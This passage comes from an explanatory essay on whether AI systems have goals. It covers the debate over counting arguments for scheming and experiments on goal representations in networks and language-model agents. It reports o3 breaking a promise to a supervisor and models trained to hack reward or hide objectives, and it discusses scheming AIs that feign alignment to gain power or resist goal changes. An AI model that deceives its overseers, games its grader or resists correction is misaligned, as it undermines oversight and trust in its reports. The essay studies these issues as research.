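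Belrose and Pope reply that this kind of reasoning fails elsewhere. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained networks to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gets most other sums wrong, so someone counting functions would expect the networks to fail on new sums. The networks succeeded. Counting assumes every function is equally likely, but gradient descent evidently doesn't pick functions at random.

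Belrose and Pope suspect that many people who worry about scheming implicitly accept something like a rule proposed by the philosopher Michael Huemer, which assigns equal probabilities only to the possibilities that explain everything else. This rule could justify counting goals even if functions can't be counted. Suppose an AI has a slot that could hold any of 1,000 goals, 990 of which would lead it to scheme. If the content of the slot explains the AI's behaviour, the rule treats the 1,000 goals as equally likely, so the chance of a schemer is 99%. Without a slot, there are no possible contents to assign equal probabilities to, so this calculation can't be made.

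### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are fundamental to explaining behaviour "goal realism", and associate it with the goal slot. They call their own view, that talking about goals is only a way of classifying patterns of behaviour, "goal reductionism". In their view, training gives an AI many heuristics that become active in different contexts, and people may or may not choose to sum these up as a goal. An AI might attribute goals to itself, but its behaviour would still be more fundamental than those goals.

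Belrose and Pope argue that realists cannot answer whether a frog snapping at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Natural selection cannot favour one aim over the other, because in the frog's surroundings black dots are usually flies. Fodor treated this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope instead follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in concluding that there is no precise inner goal for selection to favour.

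In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, David Mathers points out that this argument treats two separate claims as one. The first is that something in the brain physically represents the goal, so that changing it would change the behaviour. The second is that there is always a precise fact about what it represents. A pattern of firing neurons could make the frog snap even if there is no fact about whether the pattern represents flies or dots. The frog example therefore counts against precise goals, but the brain could still store an imprecise one.

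More generally, Belrose and Pope say that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation, and they take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than the goal. But this dependence doesn't show which one explains the other. Two locks with pins set at different heights must differ in which keys would open them, yet the pin heights explain which keys work, not the other way round.

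### The cost of a goal slot

Belrose and Pope's argument against expecting goal slots in networks is more practical. Developers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained parts. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that fully separating goals from the means of achieving them is inefficient, because the agent has to learn things that are useless for its present goal but might serve another. A commuter who only travels from home to the office can memorize one route, but to get from any of 50 places to any other, she would need 2,450 routes or a good map of the city.

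However, for someone who has to go somewhere different every day, learning a map takes far less effort than learning every route. Similarly, in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, more varied situations favour a network that does its own search. Developers train language models to attempt almost any task a user describes, so something like the map is worth learning. But these models could get each goal from the user's instructions and have no lasting goal of their own.

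One commenter on the post added that a system trained as a whole can still develop separate parts. Evolution shaped whole organisms, and they developed distinct organs. Millidge's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that a network has a goal slot, though it is only weak evidence that none exists.

### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also argue that an AI with an explicit inner objective may not pursue it. They imagine a system that plans operations for a hospital. A language model proposes $N$ plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's goal would seem to be to avoid being sued.

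Some invented numbers show why this might be wrong. Suppose the language model proposes three kinds of plan:

| Plan | Share of proposals | Estimated chance of a suit |
|---|---|---|
| Operate carefully | 90% | 2% |
| Operate in a hurry | 9.9% | 5% |
| Clean the operating room all day and never operate | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The last estimate is a mistake. In the records the classifier learned from, plans that mentioned a lot of cleaning seldom led to suits, but a hospital that never operated would soon be in trouble. If a kind of plan makes up a share $p$ of the proposals, the chance that it appears at least once among $N$ of them is

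$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

The system picks the cleaning plan whenever it appears. With 10 proposals, the plan appears about 1% of the time, so the system nearly always chooses careful surgery. With 1,000 proposals it appears 63% of the time, and with 10,000 it is almost certain to appear. As the number of proposals grows, the system goes from performing careful surgery to performing none, even though its inner objective stays the same.

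Belrose and Pope conclude that the classifier works more like an adjustment to what the language model was already likely to propose than like the system's true goal. They also doubt that a larger $N$ would ever produce a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery. Such a plan might prevent lawsuits, but the classifier would probably give a better score to a plan full of checking and cleaning.

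The planner does have something close to a goal store. An engineer could get cheaper plans by replacing the classifier with one that estimates cost, without changing the language model. Yet knowing what the classifier was meant to estimate would not have been enough to predict that the hospital would stop operating. The location claim can therefore be true of a system even when the obvious goal attribution predicts its behaviour badly. For people, the location claim seems to be false, even though the obvious goal attributions predict their behaviour well.

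The example is a good reason not to infer a system's goal from the label of one of its parts. It is less convincing as an argument that inner objectives are irrelevant, because when $N$ is large, the classifier's actual scores, including its mistakes, predict the system's choices very well. The language model in the example also isn't trained to propose plans that the classifier scores highly. Training adjusts all the parts of a network together, so its proposals and its scoring could come to fit each other much more closely. Belrose and Pope accept that real inner optimizers would look different, but expect them to have similar core dynamics.

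### True without being fundamental

Goal reductionists predict an AI's goals from its training data. If the data show people pursuing a goal and the AI imitates the data well, it will behave as if it were pursuing a similar goal. Belrose and Pope think this also holds for reinforcement learning, which they regard as a generalized kind of imitation. They present goal reductionism as a testable research programme, unlike speculation about an "inner actress" with alien motives. They acknowledge that it doesn't settle which patterns of behaviour will prevail in unfamiliar situations.

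One commenter argued that attributing a goal to a system is most useful in situations the system has not faced before. If a chess program has never promoted a pawn to a knight, a rare move that is occasionally the best one, a list of its habits, such as castling in one position and taking a knight in another, gives no reason to expect that move. Someone who assumes the program is trying to win can predict the move when a suitable position comes up.

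The same commenter compared goals to nuclear explosions. No law of physics specifies how many nuclei must split before an event counts as an explosion, and one could describe it entirely in terms of atoms and neutrons, but the explosion still happened and "it will explode" is a useful prediction. Likewise, an AI's goal could consist entirely of heuristics and still be real enough to help us predict what the AI will do. This fits Dennett's view of goals as real patterns, although Belrose and Pope think Dennett supports their position.

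The disagreement narrowed after Matthew Barnett argued, in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that a reductionist can talk about AIs wanting things just as people talk about humans wanting things. He also expected developers to deliberately build AIs with goals, some of which would turn out differently from what they intended. Belrose replied that she and Pope "did not intend to deny" that some AIs would be well described as having goals. She said they had attacked goal realism only to block one defense of the counting argument.

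Carlsmith replied that reductionism risks leaving something out of the human case. He buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there. He has a representation of that goal and of how the flight achieves it, and both help to explain the purchase. This causal claim doesn't require a separate goal store. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in a thin sense. But he thinks an AI that reasoned about explicit goals as strategic people do would have goals in a fairly substantial sense.

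He also saw little reason to accept Huemer's rule, so his version of the counting argument doesn't depend on a slot. If a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all we know is that a man ate out on Saturday, we should think he quite likely had Chinese food. Evidence about his tastes could easily change this, and evidence about what gradient descent favours could likewise change how likely we think scheming is. The analogy is weaker than it looks because goals, unlike restaurants, aren't already divided into units we can count. "Collect gold coins" could be one goal, or a thousand if we separately count each way of trading coins now against coins later.

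### A mess that might sort itself out

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has said that his concern about misaligned AI doesn't depend on a goal slot, though critics of the idea sometimes assume that everyone who fears misaligned AI believes in one. He expects the first AIs with powerful minds to be a jumble of badly connected parts with no distinct goal. He thinks this makes the problem harder, because developers would have nowhere to put the goal they intended. What such an AI ended up doing would depend on how it resolved its internal conflicts.

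Soares expects an AI to have settled on a particular goal, at least in its behaviour, by the time it is far more capable than people. He guesses that its internal structure would also be cleaner by then, and he thinks it would not let anyone change the goal at that stage.

Human behavior offers only mixed support for the idea that greater intelligence turns a muddle of motives into one goal. Carlsmith notes that some people have reflected on their motives and concluded that they really want to benefit the very distant future. But others show little interest in such reflection and manage difficult work without it, and many who do reflect still choose short-term goals. He worries that alignment researchers, some of whom care a great deal about the distant future, may be assuming that other minds would reason as they do.

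### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" when it works through a goal slot and "messy" when goals and abilities are tangled together. He considers the distinction a matter of degree and admits that he isn't fully clear about it. The messy extreme includes systems whose apparent pursuit of a goal breaks down when circumstances change slightly. He calls these systems "sphex-ish", after the Sphex wasp.

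People fall in between, and Carlsmith gives a reason to expect the same of advanced AIs. Explicit reasoning about means and ends helps an agent that meets many kinds of problem, while rules of thumb work better for one that must act quickly in a narrow range of situations. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons about every trade, but those instincts would fail with cryptocurrency. No real agent has unlimited time or meets every possible situation, so some rules of thumb will remain useful, perhaps even for AIs somewhat more capable than people.

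Writers who attribute a mesa-objective to an AI usually infer several other things about it. Four of these inferences are easy to draw when the goal is clean, but some are better supported than others when it is messy.

#### Flexible reasoning about means

An AI with a goal should be able to find new ways of reaching it when the usual way fails. This inference still holds fairly well. People can reason their way through unfamiliar tasks, and Carlsmith expects the same of any AI that matches them across many kinds of work. But people don't always use this ability, so the inference applies to only some of a messy agent's actions.

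#### Coherent behaviour in new settings

Predictions about scheming also assume that an AI will pursue the same goal in situations unlike its training. A messy goal made up of many heuristics is much less reliable in those situations, because each heuristic may fail differently. Carlsmith makes this assumption in his report, but he lists mistaken ideas about goal-directedness among his top candidates for what might be wrong with the whole alignment debate. He describes a sceptic who accepts that a network earns high reward in training but won't predict anything more from that.

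Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent AI errors are. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. Incoherence here is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a coding model must write a program that passes a test. If it fails every time, its incoherence is 0. If it passes half the time, its error is 0.5, with 0.25 from bias and 0.25 from variance, so its incoherence is 0.5. If a model steadily pursued the wrong goal, its error should come mostly from bias.

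Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less coherent their errors became. This was true even among attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more coherent and perhaps less so. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

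That forecast goes somewhat beyond the data. Most of the tasks tested knowledge or skill, and a student who guesses differently each time at a hard exam question may still want very much to pass. The results are better evidence that long tasks make these models erratic than that the models lack goals. But they make it harder to assume that a goal that seemed to explain an AI's behaviour on a short task will also explain its behaviour on a long one.

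#### Redirection by a small edit

This inference is the location claim applied to an AI, and it is the one that a messy goal damages most.

Some accounts of how schemers arise rely on a separate goal store. Carlsmith describes a network that is curious about whatever it is working on at the moment. If it cared about satisfying its curiosity over the long term, it might behave perfectly in training to protect that goal, and so earn more reward. Gradient descent could then lengthen the network's time horizon, but only if each tiny change along the way improved the reward, and caring about a slightly longer period might not. If the goal were spread across the network's heuristics, tastes and habits of attention, turning the network into a schemer might mean changing all of them at once.

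The same entanglement makes it hard to change an agent's abilities without changing its goals. In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars, which he plans to give away. While he works, a machine adjusts his brain to make good stacking more likely. If his goals were stored separately from his abilities, he would come back as the same altruist, but exceptionally good at stacking bricks. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that he would instead come back loving well-stacked bricks and revolted by badly stacked ones. This is a problem for a scheming AI that behaves well to keep training from altering its goal, although the goal might change only a little.

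Evidence from humans supports the same conclusion. Dopamine agonists changed what some Parkinson's patients pursued, but a doctor could not have used them to choose the new pursuit. People and language models both change goals easily when asked, but they do so through their ordinary understanding of the request. This does not show that anyone could produce the same change by editing one part of the person or model.

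#### Equal performance whatever the motive

If an agent has a clean goal, its reason for doing a task shouldn't affect how well it does the task. An AI that helps users in order to gain power later should help them just as well as one that simply wants to help, apart from a little time spent scheming.

Carlsmith tests this with two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or the money but loves doing the farm's tasks efficiently. Fred would probably be better at the job, because Bob would handle the animals too gently and be distracted by horror. Bob's compassion is part of his values and also affects his ability to do the job.

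The example shows that motive can affect performance, though often it doesn't. Carlsmith mentions spies who work well for governments they despise and people who take hedge fund jobs to give the money away. If a schemer did perform slightly worse, whether training would remove it depends on how much underperformance the training tolerates, which Carlsmith calls slack. Nobody knows how much slack future training will have.

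### What each side can take from people

Carlsmith suspects that scheming requires a somewhat cleaner goal than ordinary helpfulness does. A helpful AI could rely largely on good habits, while a schemer has to behave well because it judges that doing so will bring it power, and be ready to stop when that is no longer true. But scheming can't require a cleaner goal than people have. Barnett points out that politicians routinely pretend to hold more popular values than their own to win votes, and they presumably have the same mixture of plans, habits and impulses as everyone else.

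Humans are therefore a good counterexample to the argument that a network has no goal because it has no goal store. Since Belrose's clarification, she and Pope do not quite make this argument. They doubt that AIs will scheme mainly because of the kinds of behaviour they think training favours. The human case cannot answer those doubts, because gradient descent did not produce human motives. Their objection to goal slots is a weak argument against messy goals, which can guide behaviour without a slot.

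The human case gives limited support to the view that an AI can have a goal without a goal store, because it is not evidence that any particular network has a stable goal. Observers start with a good idea of what a person or animal wants and can use it to work out what that person or animal believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain, so many combinations of the two would explain the same action. Saying that the model wants to reduce its training loss may be no more accurate than saying that an animal wants to spread its genes.

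Researchers can look for better evidence inside the networks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to search for representations relevant to a goal, without assuming a particular reward. Rajcic and Søgaard observe that such methods assume that goals correspond to distinct internal states, which is part of the dispute. If a probe finds such a state and altering it changes what the network pursues, the assumption is right for that network, but a network may still have a goal even if the probe finds nothing.

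## What experiments on AI agents and their internals have found

An experiment on an AI agent can support any of the three claims about goals, depending on what researchers change and measure. Watching the agent in new situations tests only the predictive claim. To test the causal claim, researchers have to alter the agent's beliefs or the value of the outcome. To test the location claim, they have to edit the part that seems to hold the goal and check that the rest of the agent still works.

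### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave the model a text map of a grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It chose one step at a time. About 97% of its moves lay on a shortest route on 7-by-7 grids, and about 79% did on 15-by-15 grids.

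Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, to check that the model was not relying on a shortcut such as usually moving right. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference across 300 pairs of grids. This is good evidence for the predictive claim. Assuming that the model is heading for the goal square predicts most of its moves on new grids, though less well on large grids with many walls.

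The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. About 97% of all moves were optimal, though, so wasted steps towards the key made up only about 2% of the total, and some of those would have gone that way by chance. Another maze had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, and the model collected the key in 67% of runs.

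Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not fully suppress the association. But the prompt also explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up a key before opening a door, so the model may have misapplied that instruction. We can predict some of the model's mistakes by saying it is drawn to keys, but that doesn't tell us whether the cause is a desire, a habit or a misreading.

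### Reading a map from the activations

Arghal and colleagues used probes to test what the model had encoded about the grid by the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They trained the probes to classify a square as a wall, an open space, the goal or the model's own position, using the model's activations at that point and the square's coordinates. Classifying every square this way produces a map.

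The better probes labelled about 70% of squares correctly, but they also labelled several squares around the true goal as the goal. When the researchers took only the most likely goal square, it was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

Other probes were used to predict the model's upcoming moves. The best identified the next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% by chance. Longer plans were harder to recover. A probe using activations from before reasoning got all of the first five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. Reasoning seemed to make the next move easier to decode at the expense of the map, for which probe accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

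The decoded maps may explain some of the model's errors. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, so the model may sometimes have headed efficiently for the wrong location. Some of these matches must be luck, however, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

Decoding information from a model does not prove that the model uses it. Someone could estimate the time of day from an office's temperature, but the staff do not go home because of the temperature. The probe may also compute some of the information itself. The accurate maps came from probes that were small neural networks, and simpler linear probes reached only 39% on grids where the neural network probes reached 76%.

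Arghal and colleagues therefore tried activation patching, which means running the model on one input while copying in activations from another. They made pairs of small grids that differed in where the goal or the model was, so that no move was right in both. If the copied activations guide the model's choice, the model should make the move that suits the other grid. Copying at a single layer never had this effect in 456 attempts across three layers. Copying at every layer at once did change the move, but only at the description of the grid and the last fragment of text before the answer.

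That success reveals little about where the goal is. Replacing everything the network computes about one grid is almost the same as showing it the other grid, and replacing everything just before the answer is close to copying the answer. The failures are more informative, because they show that none of the three layers worked as a goal store at the places tested. Information about the goal could still be in another layer or spread over several.

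The experiments also share a limitation with the recordings from mouse brains. The probes targeted the position of the goal square, which changed from grid to grid, but the model's task was always to reach that square. Comparing grids therefore could not show how the network represented the task.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues had more success with a much simpler network (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023), which steers a mouse through a maze from a picture of the maze. Other researchers had trained the network by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

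In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, the mouse reached the cheese 71% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict whether it would do so with 82% accuracy, using three distances in each maze. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the walking distance, as if nearby cheese triggered the pursuit. They conclude that the network has several goals, each active in different circumstances. That description predicts the mouse's behaviour better than a single goal does, but its predictions are still wrong in nearly a fifth of the mazes.

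A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high activations move with the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in those channels with activations from the same channels in another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% of cases when it was in the same place.

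They then raised a single activation out of 32,768. The mouse often went to the corresponding spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well such edits work, they calculated

$$\left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/n},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the mouse takes the $i$-th step of the direct route to the target. The result is an average probability per step, which makes near and distant targets comparable. Over all the squares of medium-sized mazes with no cheese in them, it averaged 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the square worked better still, so other parts of the network must track cheese too.

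The edits redirected only part of the mouse's behaviour, and it was still drawn to the top right corner. The mouse was hard to send to places far from its usual route there, and it sometimes ignored the edited spot, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

Mini and colleagues also measured how the presence of cheese changed all the activations at this stage. Subtracting that change made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the change represented how much the mouse wants cheese, adding it should probably have made the mouse more likely to go for it. Subtracting it often seemed only to make the network act as if the cheese weren't there.

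The channels may therefore hold a belief about where the cheese is, not the goal of reaching it. If someone tells the concert-goer that the concert has moved, she will go to a different hall, but her goal is the same. But in such a simple network, pursuing cheese may just be heading for whatever spot these channels mark. On either reading, the experiment supports the causal claim, since an internal state about the cheese's position steers the mouse. It gives the location claim much weaker support, because the edit changed where the target was but could not make the mouse pursue something other than cheese.

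### Switching between targets

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, addresses the harder problem of changing what a network pursues. The network had learned a game in which it collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one item in each arm, it could take any item first, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

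Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the network take the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. It could still navigate in both cases.

Adding the same number everywhere does not single out the green key, but the thesis offers an explanation for why a positive shift leads the network to it. Activity is strongly negative at places the network still has to visit, and it rises towards zero as the network collects the items. A positive shift therefore makes the activity resemble that of a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. It is less clear why a negative shift leads to the red key.

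This comes closer to a goal store than the cheese channels do, because the network pursued a different item with the same skill. But the network had no separate part for the target. The same channels responded to all four items, at different strengths. The experimenter also couldn't choose freely among the items. In the layer where the green key was easy to select, the network took the gem first in at most 3% of runs, and the highest rate from any layer was 50%. Like a dopamine agonist, the shift acts diffusely, and its effect depends on how the system is already organized.

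Networks can also plan ahead. Arghal and colleagues cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Bush and colleagues on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Both groups found planning in networks that had learned the game from rewards alone. In their 2025 study, Bush and colleagues also altered the planned routes inside the network and could make it follow the altered ones, which changed how it went about solving a level but not its goal.

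Planning is evidence of the search that a mesa-optimizer must run. The Sokoban results are much weaker evidence of an explicitly represented objective, because every level has the same objective, so a network could have it built into the way it plans.

### Goals from the prompt

The maze network was given no instruction to look for cheese, so any goals it had came from training. The language model in the grid headed for the goal square because its prompt included that instruction. Success at a prompted goal is evidence that a model can pursue goals, but not that it has a mesa-objective, which has to come from training. In the grid experiments, only the model's weak attraction to the useless key might be a goal left over from training.

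Prompted goals can also be fragile. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The prompt told a model to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, for example. Emails from unhappy clients and news of more profitable rivals then pushed it towards maximizing profit, without ever instructing it to change its goal. In other runs the two goals swapped roles. The researchers measured drift by

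$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\; \phi_{\text{calm}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}}),$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the available money that the model invested in line with its prompted goal, first without pressure and then with it. A model that invested 80% in line with its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

The four models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, all drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. A prompt that told the model to pursue its one goal and ignore the other reduced the drift considerably. Describing a model as minimizing emissions therefore predicted its behavior well only for some wordings of the prompt and some kinds of pressure.

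In another version, the model first had to pursue profit to build up the fund, then switch to cutting emissions once the fund was large enough. The longer the profit phase, the more the models drifted afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with no drift in its purchases in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 rounds. The models were worse at selling the polluting shares they already owned than at choosing which new shares to buy.

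This version resembles a devaluation test, though Arike and colleagues did not design it as one. Profit stops serving any purpose at a known point, and the model either changes course or keeps pursuing it. Continuing after a long profit phase looks like a habit strengthened by repetition. To test for a similar effect, the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced it with exchanges in which the model's replies were nonsense, drift increased with the number of exchanges. The models seemed to continue whatever pattern was in the conversation. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

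If this was a habit, it was temporary, because it depended on the text of the conversation and a new conversation would have removed it. The study used models that are now far behind the best, and Arike and colleagues advise against using it to compare later models. They also say that it does not address goals acquired in training.

One of their observations does hint at such goals. Emails that appealed to the model's helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty caused more drift than blunt demands did. Developers train models to have those qualities, so a disposition from training may have competed with the goal in the prompt.

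### What a model does for its grader

Researchers can identify a goal that training has left in a model only in a situation where that goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated one candidate goal, the approval of the grader, which is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in reinforcement learning. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues its approval behaves the same way as one that pursues what the developers want. The two models should behave differently if they believe that the grader rewards something else.

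The simplest approach is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, a user asked a model for a random odd number, while stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But models can recognize such a prompt as a test and choose the answer they expect the testers to approve of, so a prompt cannot reliably show what a model would do if it really believed the grader had that preference.

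Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented a fictional situation as fact. They trained one copy of the model on documents saying that the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how an AI responded, so the model could not imitate a described response.

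The measure compares the two copies. If $f$ is some behaviour, $G$ the grader and $D$ the developer, then

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\text{not }f}) - R(G_{\text{not }f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often a copy shows the behaviour, given what it has learned about each party's wishes. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Setting the two parties against each other is essential. In earlier attempts with one party at a time, models inferred that if one party liked a feature, the others probably did too.

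Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, both saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. The task then turned out to require the tool. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
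|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Beliefs about the grader strongly affected the late version and had much less effect on the early version. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report. The researchers also ran 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the gaps in the grader's favour grew over four stages of training, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the late version had merely become more responsive to anyone's wishes.

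The method also works fairly well where the answer is known. Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the grader, the user or the company's leadership, and the gaps usually identified the party each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four tests. Redwood Research, a safety organization, supplied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by rewriting the checks. Its average gap in one style test was 86 points, compared with 33 for the model it was based on.

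These results are strong evidence that a goal from training affected the model's behavior. The late version of o3 had no instruction to please a grader, yet changing its beliefs about the grader changed whether it kept its word. The results don't support the claim that the goal is stored in a particular part of the network, because the researchers retrained the whole network. They also don't establish a mesa-objective in the strict sense. The test can't distinguish whether the model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It also doesn't show that the model searches among options for the one the grader would like best. The trend comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short.

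Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Fable 5, in which probes found distinct representations of environments that were easier and harder to exploit for reward. Altering activations to counteract the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. This supports the causal claim more directly than new documents do, but it doesn't show how much of what the model pursues depends on this representation.

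In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model a goal and tested whether others could find it. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and to keep quiet about it. Part of the training used documents about what those systems prefer. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The exercise shows that investigators can sometimes find a goal that came from training, but not how often ordinary training produces such goals, because the researchers put this one there deliberately.

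### Devaluing an outcome for a language model

Højmark and colleagues changed which behaviour earned the grader's approval, but not how much that approval was worth. Their experiment is therefore closer to contingency degradation than to outcome devaluation. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe how a devaluation test could run on a language-model agent. They propose it as a way to compare explanations of compulsive behaviour in people, but it would suit any claim that an agent acts for the sake of an outcome. The test has three stages:

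1. The agent learns from the consequences of its actions, by earning rewards for its responses to certain cues. One copy trains briefly, and an identical copy trains for much longer.
2. The experimenter makes the outcome worthless, either silently, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or by telling the agent that it is now worthless.
3. The agent responds to the cues again without any feedback, so that it cannot learn during the test.

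Suppose an agent can use one program to earn blue tokens and another to earn green ones, and that it exchanges both for points. In the silent version, the agent would exchange tokens in a separate phase, find that blue ones were no longer worth any points, and then return to the two programs. If it used the blue program less than a control agent did after its green tokens had lost their value, its use of that program must depend on some state about blue tokens.

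The agent has to be able to detect the outcome. A rat tastes its pellet, but in ordinary reinforcement learning the reward adjusts a network's weights and need not be one of its inputs. An agent that never received information about its rewards could hardly notice that one had become worthless. Showing the agent tokens or a running score would solve this.

Telling the agent is simpler, but the result is harder to interpret. An agent that stops after reading that blue tokens are worthless may be following what it takes to be an instruction, and so pursuing a goal from the prompt regardless of what it learned in training. The silent version avoids this problem, but an agent that carries on may have failed to learn that the tokens had changed. The experimenter could check by letting it choose between a blue token and a green one.

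Schulz and Scheuber would also give an untrained copy of the agent a written account of the training, to see whether reading about it produces the same behaviour. If the trained agent keeps responding for a worthless outcome, they would use three further results to find out why:

| Explanation | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | If the experimenter silences the path from cue to response |
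|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Carries on after brief or long training alike | Poor | Still carries on |
| Strong habit | Carries on only after long training | Good | Stops |

Schulz and Scheuber have proposed this test but not run it, though they report related experiments. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, showed signs of using a model of which actions lead to which outcomes in a choice task presented as text. In their own study, they trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair did the same things and earned the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. The chance of this would be 1 in 65,536 if neither copy had an advantage. Whether a copy's actions had affected its rewards evidently had a lasting effect on the copy, but the experiment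 did not test whether either copy was acting for the reward.

Silencing the path from cue to response would be the most informative part of the proposed test and probably the most difficult. It requires a network in which habits and goal-directed control are separate enough that one can be switched off while the other keeps working. The cheese channels had backups elsewhere in their network, and copying one layer at a time did not change the language model's moves in the grid. If habits and goals are similarly entangled, researchers will have to rely on the behavioural results, as they mostly do with people.

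## Where the comparison between people and networks breaks down

Researchers judge AI agents by their behaviour, as people judge one another. But people rely on a lot of background knowledge when they do this, and much of it does not apply to networks.

### Knowing what people tend to want

The neighbour who saw the concert-goer take three turns could be 95% sure she was going to the concert hall, but only because there were two possible destinations. Suppose there had been 20 more, all equally likely beforehand, and that someone going to any of these would take each turn with probability 0.5. The same three turns would then have made the neighbour only about 17% sure. Observers can usually rule out most of the alternatives in advance when they are watching a person. They know from their own experience that people get hungry and tired, dislike pain and mostly enjoy company, but nobody has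 comparable knowledge of what a network might pursue.

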